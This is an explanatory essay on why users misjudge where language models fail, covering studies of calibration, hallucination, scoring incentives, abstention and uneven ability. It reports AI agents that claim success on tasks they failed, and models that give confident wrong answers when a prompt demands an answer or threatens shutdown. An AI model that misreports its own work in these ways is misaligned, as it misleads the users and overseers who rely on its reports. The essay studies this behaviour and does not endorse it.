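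The researchers tested eight real models for this effect, using their predictor to estimate what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations matched GPT-4 best. When mistakes were so serious that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on the model, expectations matched GPT-4 worst. People see more right answers from a better model, and these raise their expectations even for the questions it will get wrong.

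This last result is weaker than it sounds. With mistakes weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt the answers that are wrong. It was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for the best-scoring model, a much smaller one called Alpaca. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions per model, so the gap of about one percentage point could be due to chance. More importantly, people gave each of the eight models about a 61% or 62% chance of correctly answering questions it would get wrong.

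### Why human patterns mislead

People can infer what others are able to do because related human abilities usually occur together. Schools teach single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus, so almost everyone who can do the second has learned the first. A language model learns both from text, in no particular order, and its success can depend on things that would hardly matter for a person, such as the probability of the message hidden in a cipher. A user who saw GPT-4 decode two ordinary sentences would have expected it to decode a string of part numbers as well.

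*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated and tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

People also seem to base their predictions of a model's choices on how humans behave. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For example, if people typically put £40 of £100 into a risky investment and the model put in £80, a typical prediction might be £50. The experiment supports this explanation, but it did not measure how well people foresee failures, because the choices need not be right or wrong.

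*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before it begins to answer contains information about whether it will succeed on a mathematics or programming problem. Which problems were difficult depended on the model and differed systematically from human judgements of difficulty. A user who sorts problems into easy and hard by human standards will therefore misclassify some of them.

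Users also cannot safely judge which tasks a model will do well by grouping them by subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on estimating facts about individuals from other information about them. Performance varied widely between tasks that drew on the same dataset. A company might find that a model predicts customers' incomes well from their survey answers, and assume that it can also predict car ownership from the same survey. The results suggest that the company should test the second task separately, because knowledge of the subject did not explain where the models succeeded.

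### Fluent answers and claims of success

Users who cannot foresee a failure may still hope to recognise it in the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Most were not experts in the subjects of the harder questions, so they had to rely on the explanation.

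Participants who saw the models' normal explanations generally overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A long, orderly explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, since it takes effort to write and someone who doesn't understand the subject will often get stuck. A language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, because its training rewards it for writing text that resembles what people write.

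UC Irvine (2025) quotes Steyvers on two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate a model's answers are and how accurate people think they are. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a user expects 90% on every answer. The user could correct the average by learning to expect 60%, but still not know which 40% of answers to reject. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the models word their explanations to match the models' internal confidence.

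The amount of overestimation in this experiment may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the three models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to more accurate answers would expect too much of these, even if they judged the model well in ordinary use. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, because the researchers themselves varied the length of the explanations.

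These models are old, and newer ones are right far more often, but their remaining errors can be just as well written. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that unreliable AI advice can leave people three times less accurate but twice as confident. These effects would depend heavily on how bad the advice was, but the combination is still worrying because people who feel surer have less reason to check.

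An AI agent can also mislead people by reporting success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined what agents reported when automatic checks showed that they had failed. In simulated customer service, the agents claimed success in 45% of their failures for an airline and 48% for a shop. A customer told that a flight change had gone through might not discover the failure until they reached the airport. The highest rate of false success claims in the study came from a reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. More reasoning evidently does not guarantee that an agent will check its work, and it may instead produce reasons for believing that the job is done.

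### Whether experience teaches the limits

A natural objection is that the experiments studied people too early. Someone who uses the same model every day will see it fail, learn what it is bad at and stop giving it those tasks. People learn the quirks of cars and colleagues this way, but participants in a survey lasting a few minutes cannot.

Users can learn some of a model's limits from experience. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for collecting people's own notes on how their conversations with models went. One student reported that a model could not solve a programming problem, so they switched to another programming language. The student learned of this limit immediately because they could see that the program did not work.

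Users learn nothing from other failures because they don't notice them. Another user in the same project asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources, checked them, and found only four useful. Someone who copied all 25 into an essay without checking might have concluded that the model was good at finding sources. *MonitrLLM* acknowledges that its count of such failures is almost certainly too low for this reason. A student who used a model for mathematics wrote, "It was extremely helpful! I got my answer", which shows only that the student was satisfied.

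Even a careful user may be slow to learn where a model fails. Suppose one task in 50 is of a kind the model always gets wrong, and the user checks one result in ten at random. On average, the user will hand over 500 tasks before catching the first failure, and will have missed nine others by then. Checks that find no errors are also less reassuring than they seem. If a user checks 20 results of one kind and all are right, the model could still be failing on 14% of such tasks, because at that rate 20 results in a row would all be right about one time in 20.

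People also have to draw the right lesson from the failures they notice. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* kept expecting the AI's abilities to be highly correlated after seeing evidence to the contrary, and did not form a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses. Experience can also make people trust AI too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially reluctant to use a forecasting program after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. A user who reacts like this to one bad answer will avoid the model on tasks it does well.

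What users learn about a system can also go out of date. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that which problems are difficult for a model depends partly on the settings used to generate its answers. A company can change those settings or replace the model without changing anything users would notice on the screen. Users would then still be relying on what they learned about the old system.

A proper test of the reply would follow the same people through months of work with a current model, and none of these studies does that. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating surveys like theirs as people come to understand the models better. A repeat might well find that regular users have become good at predicting common and obvious failures, but there is much less reason to expect this for failures that are rare or silent.

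How much users learn may depend as much on whether they can check the facts as on their experience. The study of agents' false claims also simulated customer service for a telephone company, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem had gone away. The agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures there, compared with almost half in the airline and shop simulations. The customer's ability to check is only a hypothesis for the difference in the study, since the three settings differed in other ways too. If it is right, giving customers a way to check would reduce false claims of success and let customers see the failures that remain.

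## Whether a model signals that it has reached its limit

A customer who cannot check whether a flight change went through could still avoid a surprise at the airport if the agent reported that the change had failed or might have failed. MYCIN gave this kind of warning for unlisted bacteria, but not for cholera. A general-purpose model has no list of known cases, so any warning has to come from an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

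### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and attach a confidence to every answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Model A's right answers | Model B's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 180 (60%) |
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because the share of right answers in every row equals the stated confidence. Model B is overconfident by 20 points at the two lower levels and by 15 at the highest. Model B's expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers at each level, is 17.5 points.

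Good calibration does not guarantee a useful warning. A hypothetical Model C that is right 66% of the time, as B is, and attaches "66%" to every answer would have zero calibration error, but a user with time to check 200 answers could not tell which ones to check. B's confidence figures, though inflated, would help more, because 60% of its least confident answers are wrong, compared with only 20% of its most confident ones.

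Unlike C, B has discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the random-pair test used for failure predictors, B scores 68% and C scores 50%.

### Probabilities and words

A language model's confidence can mean the probabilities it computes or the certainty expressed in its wording. Researchers can often read the probability directly on a multiple-choice question, where the model might give 70% to the letter B. This is harder in ordinary prose because the model may split its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". A low probability for one sentence may therefore reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the city.

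A model produces phrases such as "I'm 90% sure" and "I don't know" in the same way as the rest of its answer. Nothing forces "I'm 90% sure" to match a probability of 90%.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might represent its ignorance accurately by spreading its probability almost evenly over 365 dates. But its answer has to name one date, and "3 July" looks the same whether its probability was 99% or 0.3%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, but someone who asked only once would have seen no sign of uncertainty.

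### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training but less well after reinforcement learning. The charts cover one old model and one kind of question, but there is a mathematical reason to expect the pattern.

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right continuation. If a model gives its top option 90% on a set of two-option questions, but that option is right only 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.76 (using natural logarithms). Giving the top option 70% instead would lower the loss to 0.61, and no other figure would make it lower. Pretraining therefore pushes the probability towards the true success rate.

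Training that rewards right answers instead pushes the probability of the model's favourite answer towards 100%, even if that answer is right less often. Suppose a model chooses between two options, its favourite is right on 70% of the questions, and it earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it picks its favourite 70% of the time, it earns an average of 0.58 points per question. If it always picks its favourite, it earns 0.70.

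Kalai and colleagues argue that good calibration in pretraining leads models to make false statements. Text that begins "She was born on" usually continues with a date, so a model that imitates text well will supply a date even if its training data didn't contain the right one. The researchers prove, for an idealised set of facts with no pattern to learn, that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times in the data.

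The proof uses the model as a judge. Take all the plausible statements on a subject, *V* of them valid and *E* of them errors. The judge accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, and it faces a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For one person's unknown birthday, *V* is 1 and *E* is 364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. This is correct for every date except the true one, which gives the judge an error rate of one half. With *δ* at zero, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

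A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider these errors inevitable only for pretrained models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point, noting that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that did so would give a high probability to "I don't know" where its training text had a date, so it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Some loss of that calibration is desirable because what a finished model writes when it lacks the answer matters more.

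### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied this in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be.

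Larger models with more instruction training got more questions right. They also avoided fewer questions, and wrong answers largely replaced the avoidant ones. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose faster than errors did, though a sensible system would avoid more of the harder questions. Users could not count on a model to make no mistakes at any level of difficulty, although GPT-4 came close to making none on the easier science questions.

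Zhou and colleagues compared some LLaMA and BLOOM models with instruction-trained versions that had the same pretraining. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Among models without instruction training, larger ones also gave more wrong answers, and wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures.

Much of the early models' avoidance was also text that did not address the question. A user could see that such a reply was useless, but it did not include a statement that the model lacked the answer. The later models avoided fewer questions, but when they did, their replies were more likely to include one.

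The study left out reasoning models and models that use tools, and the drop in avoidance no longer holds for all models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 2.6% of them and got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. The finding that models make errors at every level of difficulty has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models of late 2026 still got some easy questions wrong when they had to be right every time.

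### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident wrong answers to the way most tests are scored. If a right answer gets one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, guessing always raises the expected score. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.05 points on average. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% versus 16.0%), although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

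They propose charging for wrong answers and stating the charge in the question. Choose a threshold *t*, the confidence below which a model should decline, and make each wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. (The 2025 paper lists a cost of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

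| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row shows the usual scoring, under which it is always worth giving an answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could score lower than an answer containing factual errors.

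The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that an incentive exists. Developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers regardless of how public leaderboards score them. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, released GPT-5-mini even though its refusals lowered its accuracy.

The 2026 paper shows how scoring models only on accuracy could lead a developer to reject an improvement. The researchers had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the two answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When one point was deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

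The researchers then told the models how they would score the answers. The models declined more questions as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double-answer method, so they would have done better to decline every question. Scoring that rewards guessing cannot fully explain this, because the question stated the penalty. Either earlier training had left a habit of answering that an instruction could not undo, or the models overestimated their chances of being right.

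Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Their scheme also treats small and large errors alike and leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which a user may want.

### What current models do when they lack the answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches the 50% row of the table above. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right.

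At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, yet none got more than 39% right. Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly (its accuracy minus its index). The table gives figures for four older models, calculated in a similar way.

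| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gets nearly twice as many questions right as Opus 4.1 and gives fewer wrong answers, so any given answer is much more likely to be right. But when it does not have the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than Opus 4.1 was. Its higher score comes from knowing more facts, and its remaining gaps are harder to see. (The comparison assumes that the questions have stayed much the same since launch, and rounding could move Fable 5.1's rate by about four points.)

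The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, however few it gets right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the newer leaderboard, so frequent declining is not confined to weak models. The benchmark's makers also chose questions that leading models found difficult, so its error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use.

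### Prompts that demand an answer

A model that can decline questions may stop doing so if someone tells it to answer. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, but only 1.5% when told to make its best guess. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

These figures also show that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing which questions to decline. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the test's questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of those it gave when free to decline. Its choice to decline was a useful signal of its limits, and one sentence in the prompt hid that signal from the user.

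In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested this effect on 11 models with 291 tasks, including unanswerable questions, ambiguous requests and draft solutions that might contain errors. When Kumar added instructions such as "Answer ALL questions" and "Do not refuse", accuracy fell significantly in eight of the 11 models, or seven after a standard correction for running 11 tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 58%, and GPT-5.4's from 78% to 62%.

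Kumar also threatened to shut the models down, which made almost no difference on its own. But with both a threat and the instruction, the share of unanswerable questions that DeepSeek V4 Pro declined fell from 100% to 16%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones held steady.

Part of this is obedience. A model that picks a letter after being told not to refuse has followed the instruction, but Kumar's scoring counts that as a failure. In the error-finding tasks, the model was told that the solution was correct, so those tasks measured deference to a false claim more than willingness to abstain. Either way, the user sees a confident answer to an unanswerable question. Kumar notes that companies give similar instructions to customer-service bots, and the person reading the bot's reply may not know about those instructions.

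The two Claude models in the study barely changed overall, though they asked for clarification less often. Kumar attributes this stability to Anthropic's training. Two models from one company are weak evidence for that explanation, but they show that a model can follow ordinary instructions and still abstain when a prompt demands an answer.

### Agents that rate their own work

An agent working on a long task needs to estimate whether a whole series of actions succeeded, which is harder than judging one fact. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on tasks from two benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA required web browsing and work with files, and the 26 from τ-bench were simulated requests to an airline's customer service. The agents attempted every task five times and rated their confidence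 after finishing.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence on all 100 is like Model C. Its manager learns the failure rate but has to check all 100 tasks to find the 20 failures.

The most recent models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have stronger successors. The study's 26 airline tasks are also too few for fine comparisons. The benchmark originally had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents looked better calibrated on the corrected set than on the full one. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

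Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent would not need to predict its failures if it were always right, but the agents they tested were far from perfect. Accuracy also does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, like the transcription service that always failed on one accent, or on different tasks in each run. Many agents in the study could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a list of difficult tasks would not have been enough to identify the failures.

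These agents also gave their ratings only at the end, when an airline agent might already have cancelled the wrong booking.

### Where the signal is lost

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest a cause in pretraining. People monitor their own work mostly in private and seldom write the process down, so text contains the results but little of the monitoring itself. In one of their examples, a coding agent built an app for practising chess endgames and filled it with illegal positions. The agent did not check them with the chess library that the app already included. They argue that even a novice programmer would have made sure the app worked.

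Mineault and colleagues think the larger post-training effort that began with GPT-4 has helped models recover from some of their errors. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the 80% time horizon was about 0.3 of the 50% horizon, as expected from a constant failure rate. From GPT-4 onwards the ratio has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. Mineault and colleagues take the lower ratio as a sign of error recovery. This is weak evidence, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could lower the ratio without any self-monitoring, as Zhao's argument about METR's curves implies.

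On short factual questions, models fail to signal their limits mainly because of how they are trained and scored after pretraining. Pretraining does produce the plausible wrong date, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that larger pretrained models produce more such errors. But it also leaves the model with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty fairly well. Later training and scoring can hide that uncertainty or lead the model to express it, as the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows. A developer who rewarded "I don't know" over a wrong answer could build on those probabilities.

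The evidence on long tasks is less clear. Agents have become better at estimating how often they fail, but not consistently better at telling which attempts failed. This would make sense if pretraining gave them little to build on. Comparing a model's self-ratings before and after post-training would test this, but models can seldom carry out long tasks before post-training. If Mineault and colleagues are right, changing the scoring will not be enough, and developers will also need training data that shows people noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

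## Uneven ability, and whether more training makes limits harder to find

When a model gives no warning, its users have to judge where its limits lie, and those limits are often in odd places. A model that helps prove a new theorem may miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. AI researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this unevenness in a model's abilities across tasks, judged against the pattern of human abilities.

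Jaggedness describes the shape of the boundary between what a system can and cannot do. A boundary can be jagged or smooth whether the system's scope is narrow or wide, whether performance drops suddenly or gradually at the boundary, and whether or not users know where the boundary is. A pocket calculator is extremely jagged, since it multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly and cannot read a shopping list, but its users know its limits. An essay-marking program that was slightly worse than a teacher on every kind of essay would be smooth, but its users might still not know which marks were wrong.

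Jaggedness helps hide a boundary because people tend to judge what a system can do by what humans find easy or hard. By that standard, the consultants using GPT-4 had no reason to expect a failure. Users of a jagged system need some other guide, such as a list of weak spots, a warning from the system or long experience.

Some writers use the word more loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several kinds of jaggedness in recent research, and one of them is performance that collapses as problems get harder. That is an abrupt boundary, and a system could have one while matching the human pattern exactly. (Most people's mental multiplication collapses somewhere between two digits and four.)

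### An index of jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to quantify jaggedness. They work at Google DeepMind and illustrate the method with two of Google's models.

For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another. The answer, *z*, is the model's distance above or below the average person, in units of ordinary human variation. They cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's own *z*-scores over all *N* tasks:

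*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × the sum of (*z* − average *z*)² ]

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z*-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that preceded the games of ARC-AGI-3, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini scored 41%, a *z*-score of −1.02. The two *z*-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from that average, so the index is 1.50.

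The table adds the next model and an imaginary one with full marks on both tests.

| Model | *z* for mathematics | *z* for visual puzzles | Average *z* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Full marks on both | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Gemini 3 Pro is smoother than its predecessor on this measure because it improved far more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, where there was little room to improve. Two tasks are much too few to show that Gemini became smoother in general, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the calculation.

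The last row shows that the index doesn't measure failure. The imaginary model never fails on either test and still scores 0.47, because full marks are more exceptional among competition entrants than among people who try the puzzles. A model that was equally bad at everything would score zero, as would one that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above at another, because the index caps both figures at 3.

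The indices also depend on which people set the human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from keen competitors, while the puzzle baseline is closer to the general public. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test, both Gemini models would presumably have reached the cap, and their indices would have been about 2.0 and 1.3.

Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data might make a model's abilities more even, and that post-training aimed at particular goals might make them more jagged. They did not test either idea. They also allow that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could train away its own weaknesses.

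### Jumps between similar tasks

An index over broad subjects cannot show whether a model's ability jumps between tasks that look alike, and these jumps are what surprise users. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measures them in 12 models using 50 computer-generated betting games. Each game has a score on five features, such as how many positions it allows and how much the best move depends on what happens later in the deal. The researchers predicted a model's strength on each game from its strength on the other 49, using a smooth function of the features. The model's "local jaggedness" is the spread of the prediction errors, corrected for sampling noise.

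Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, was the most erratic, at 0.35. Qwen 3.5 came next at 0.17, and the leading models of April 2026 were between 0.08 and 0.12. Among these models, the stronger ones were easier to predict from one game to the next, but still not easy. Even for GPT-6 Astra, the features explained only about a third of the variation in strength, and few users have results from 49 similar tasks to work from.

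### Easy questions that strong models miss

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect questions that people find easy and models get wrong. They began with failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them into single skills such as counting objects, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. They built a "family" of four close variants from each surviving question, and the exam has 136 families. In one question, the model is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

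The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. The same five models passed 80.5% to 92.4% of families, and a much weaker model passed 18.6%.

With four attempts at each variant, a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family. If its errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass 0.97^16 of the families, or 61%, and one that was right 98% of the time would pass 72%. The real models passed considerably more than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of the questions.

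Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, so a question with an image produced errors at about twice the rate of one without. Judging positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all errors, and counting objects for 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

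The exam shows that some models that can solve open problems in mathematics also fail on easy questions. It cannot show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues discarded every candidate question that all five of their test models got right each time.

Other vision tests show the same concentration of failures. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times on 2,876 questions. All eight failed every time on 16% of the questions overall and on 62% of those about counting. Astra later ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but it was worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour, despite being the better model overall.

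### Where the unevenness comes from

An obvious explanation for uneven ability is that a model does well where it had plenty of training data and badly where it had little or none. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) instead proposes that training can make only a limited amount of adjustment, and that most of it goes to whatever reduces the measured error fastest. Some abilities then improve quickly while others don't improve.

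In a large model, nobody can list all the steps a task requires, which makes such explanations hard to test. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) therefore uses a task small enough to check completely. In each round, a board with five slots receives four weights. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board Low, 24 or more makes it High, and anything in between makes it Neutral. A High board turns a hidden switch on, a Low board turns it off, and a Neutral board leaves it unchanged. While the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being Low and a 25% chance of being High. While it is on, those two chances swap. A small neural network receives the weights on each board in turn and must output the probabilities for the next one.

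The networks' average error was tiny, but on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, their probabilities were off by 25 percentage points, as much as they would be if the switch were in the opposite position. In a later round of the study, Tsiokos checked three networks on all 24,435 possible boards. Together they misread a board's category 473 times. In 433 of these cases, the board's slot 1 total was at a cut-off or one unit away, although such boards make up less than 4% of the set.

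More practice on boards near the cut-offs did not reliably fix this, but changing how information moved through the network helped. Tsiokos had trained some networks to report the slot totals as a separate output. They did this fairly well, yet they misread more boards than networks trained on the prediction alone. Three of them made 331, 725 and 637 misreadings. When Tsiokos fed the reported totals into the prediction, the figures fell to 117, 43 and 39. The training data were identical in both versions, so gaps in coverage cannot fully explain the misreadings. A network can compute the right totals without using them in its prediction.

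Further training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos took networks that added up the slots perfectly and trained them on the prediction alone. After a single update, they got 13, 2 and 11 of 128 test boards right.

These networks have about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a language model, and Tsiokos ran each version only three times. The experiment proves that unevenness can arise without any gap in the data, but it is unknown how much of the unevenness in large models arises this way.

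### Gans's bridge

Coverage is still the easiest cause to treat mathematically. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out what it would mean for users if a model's knowledge consisted of scattered points with gaps between them. The underlying question is when someone should adopt a tool if they cannot see where it fails.

The tasks an AI system gets right are like the pylons of a bridge, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also affects bus passengers, more of whom arrive during the long gaps between buses than during the short ones.

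The full model replaces the regular bridge with random gaps:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length.
2. Between two points the system estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. The true answers wander at random between the points, so the estimate gets worse with distance from them. In a gap of length *X*, at a distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at either end and *X*/4 in the middle, and it averages *X*/6 over the gap.
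3. The average gap is 1/*λ*. A user's task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, for the same reason as on the bridge, and for randomly scattered points the average gap around a task is twice as long, 2/*λ*.
4. The mean error that users experience is therefore (1/6) × (2/*λ*), which is 1/(3*λ*).

Someone who picked gaps at random and tested the system on one question from each would measure only half that error. Gans thinks many benchmarks do something similar by including the same number of questions on every subject.

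In this model, a larger AI system has more known points. Doubling *λ* halves the mean error, and adding points never makes performance on any task worse. But the gaps remain just as uneven relative to one another. On the bridge, twice as many pylons would give spans of 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average would fall to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, so the walker's average would still be 1.36 times the engineer's.

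That result depends on where the new points go. Gans assumes that they land at random, or that every span shrinks in proportion. If the builders instead split the 8-metre span in half with one new pylon, the spans become 2, 4 and 4 metres. The engineer's average is then 3.3 and the walker's 3.6, only 1.08 times as much. Gans shows that splitting the longest gap is always the best use of one extra point, but on a benchmark that counts every gap equally, a new point anywhere else would improve the score just as much. Whether real training makes models more even therefore depends on developers' choices, which the mathematics cannot determine.

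### What it costs not to see the gaps

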